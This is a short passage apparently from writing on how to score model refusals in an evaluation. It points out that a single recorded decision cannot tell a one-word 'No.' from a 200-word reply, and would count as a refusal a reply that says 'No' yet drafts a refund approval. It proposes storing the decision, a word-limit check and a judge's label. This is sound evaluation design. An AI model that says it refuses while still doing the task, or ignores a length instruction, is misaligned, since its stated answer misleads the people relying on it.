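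This method records the same decision for "No." and the 200-word reply, so it doesn't show whether the model followed the one-word instruction. It would also record a refusal when a reply says "No" and then drafts the message approving the refund. A study of refusals can capture these differences by storing three results for each reply: the decision, the program's check of the word limit, and a judge's label for whether the rest of the reply carries out the request.
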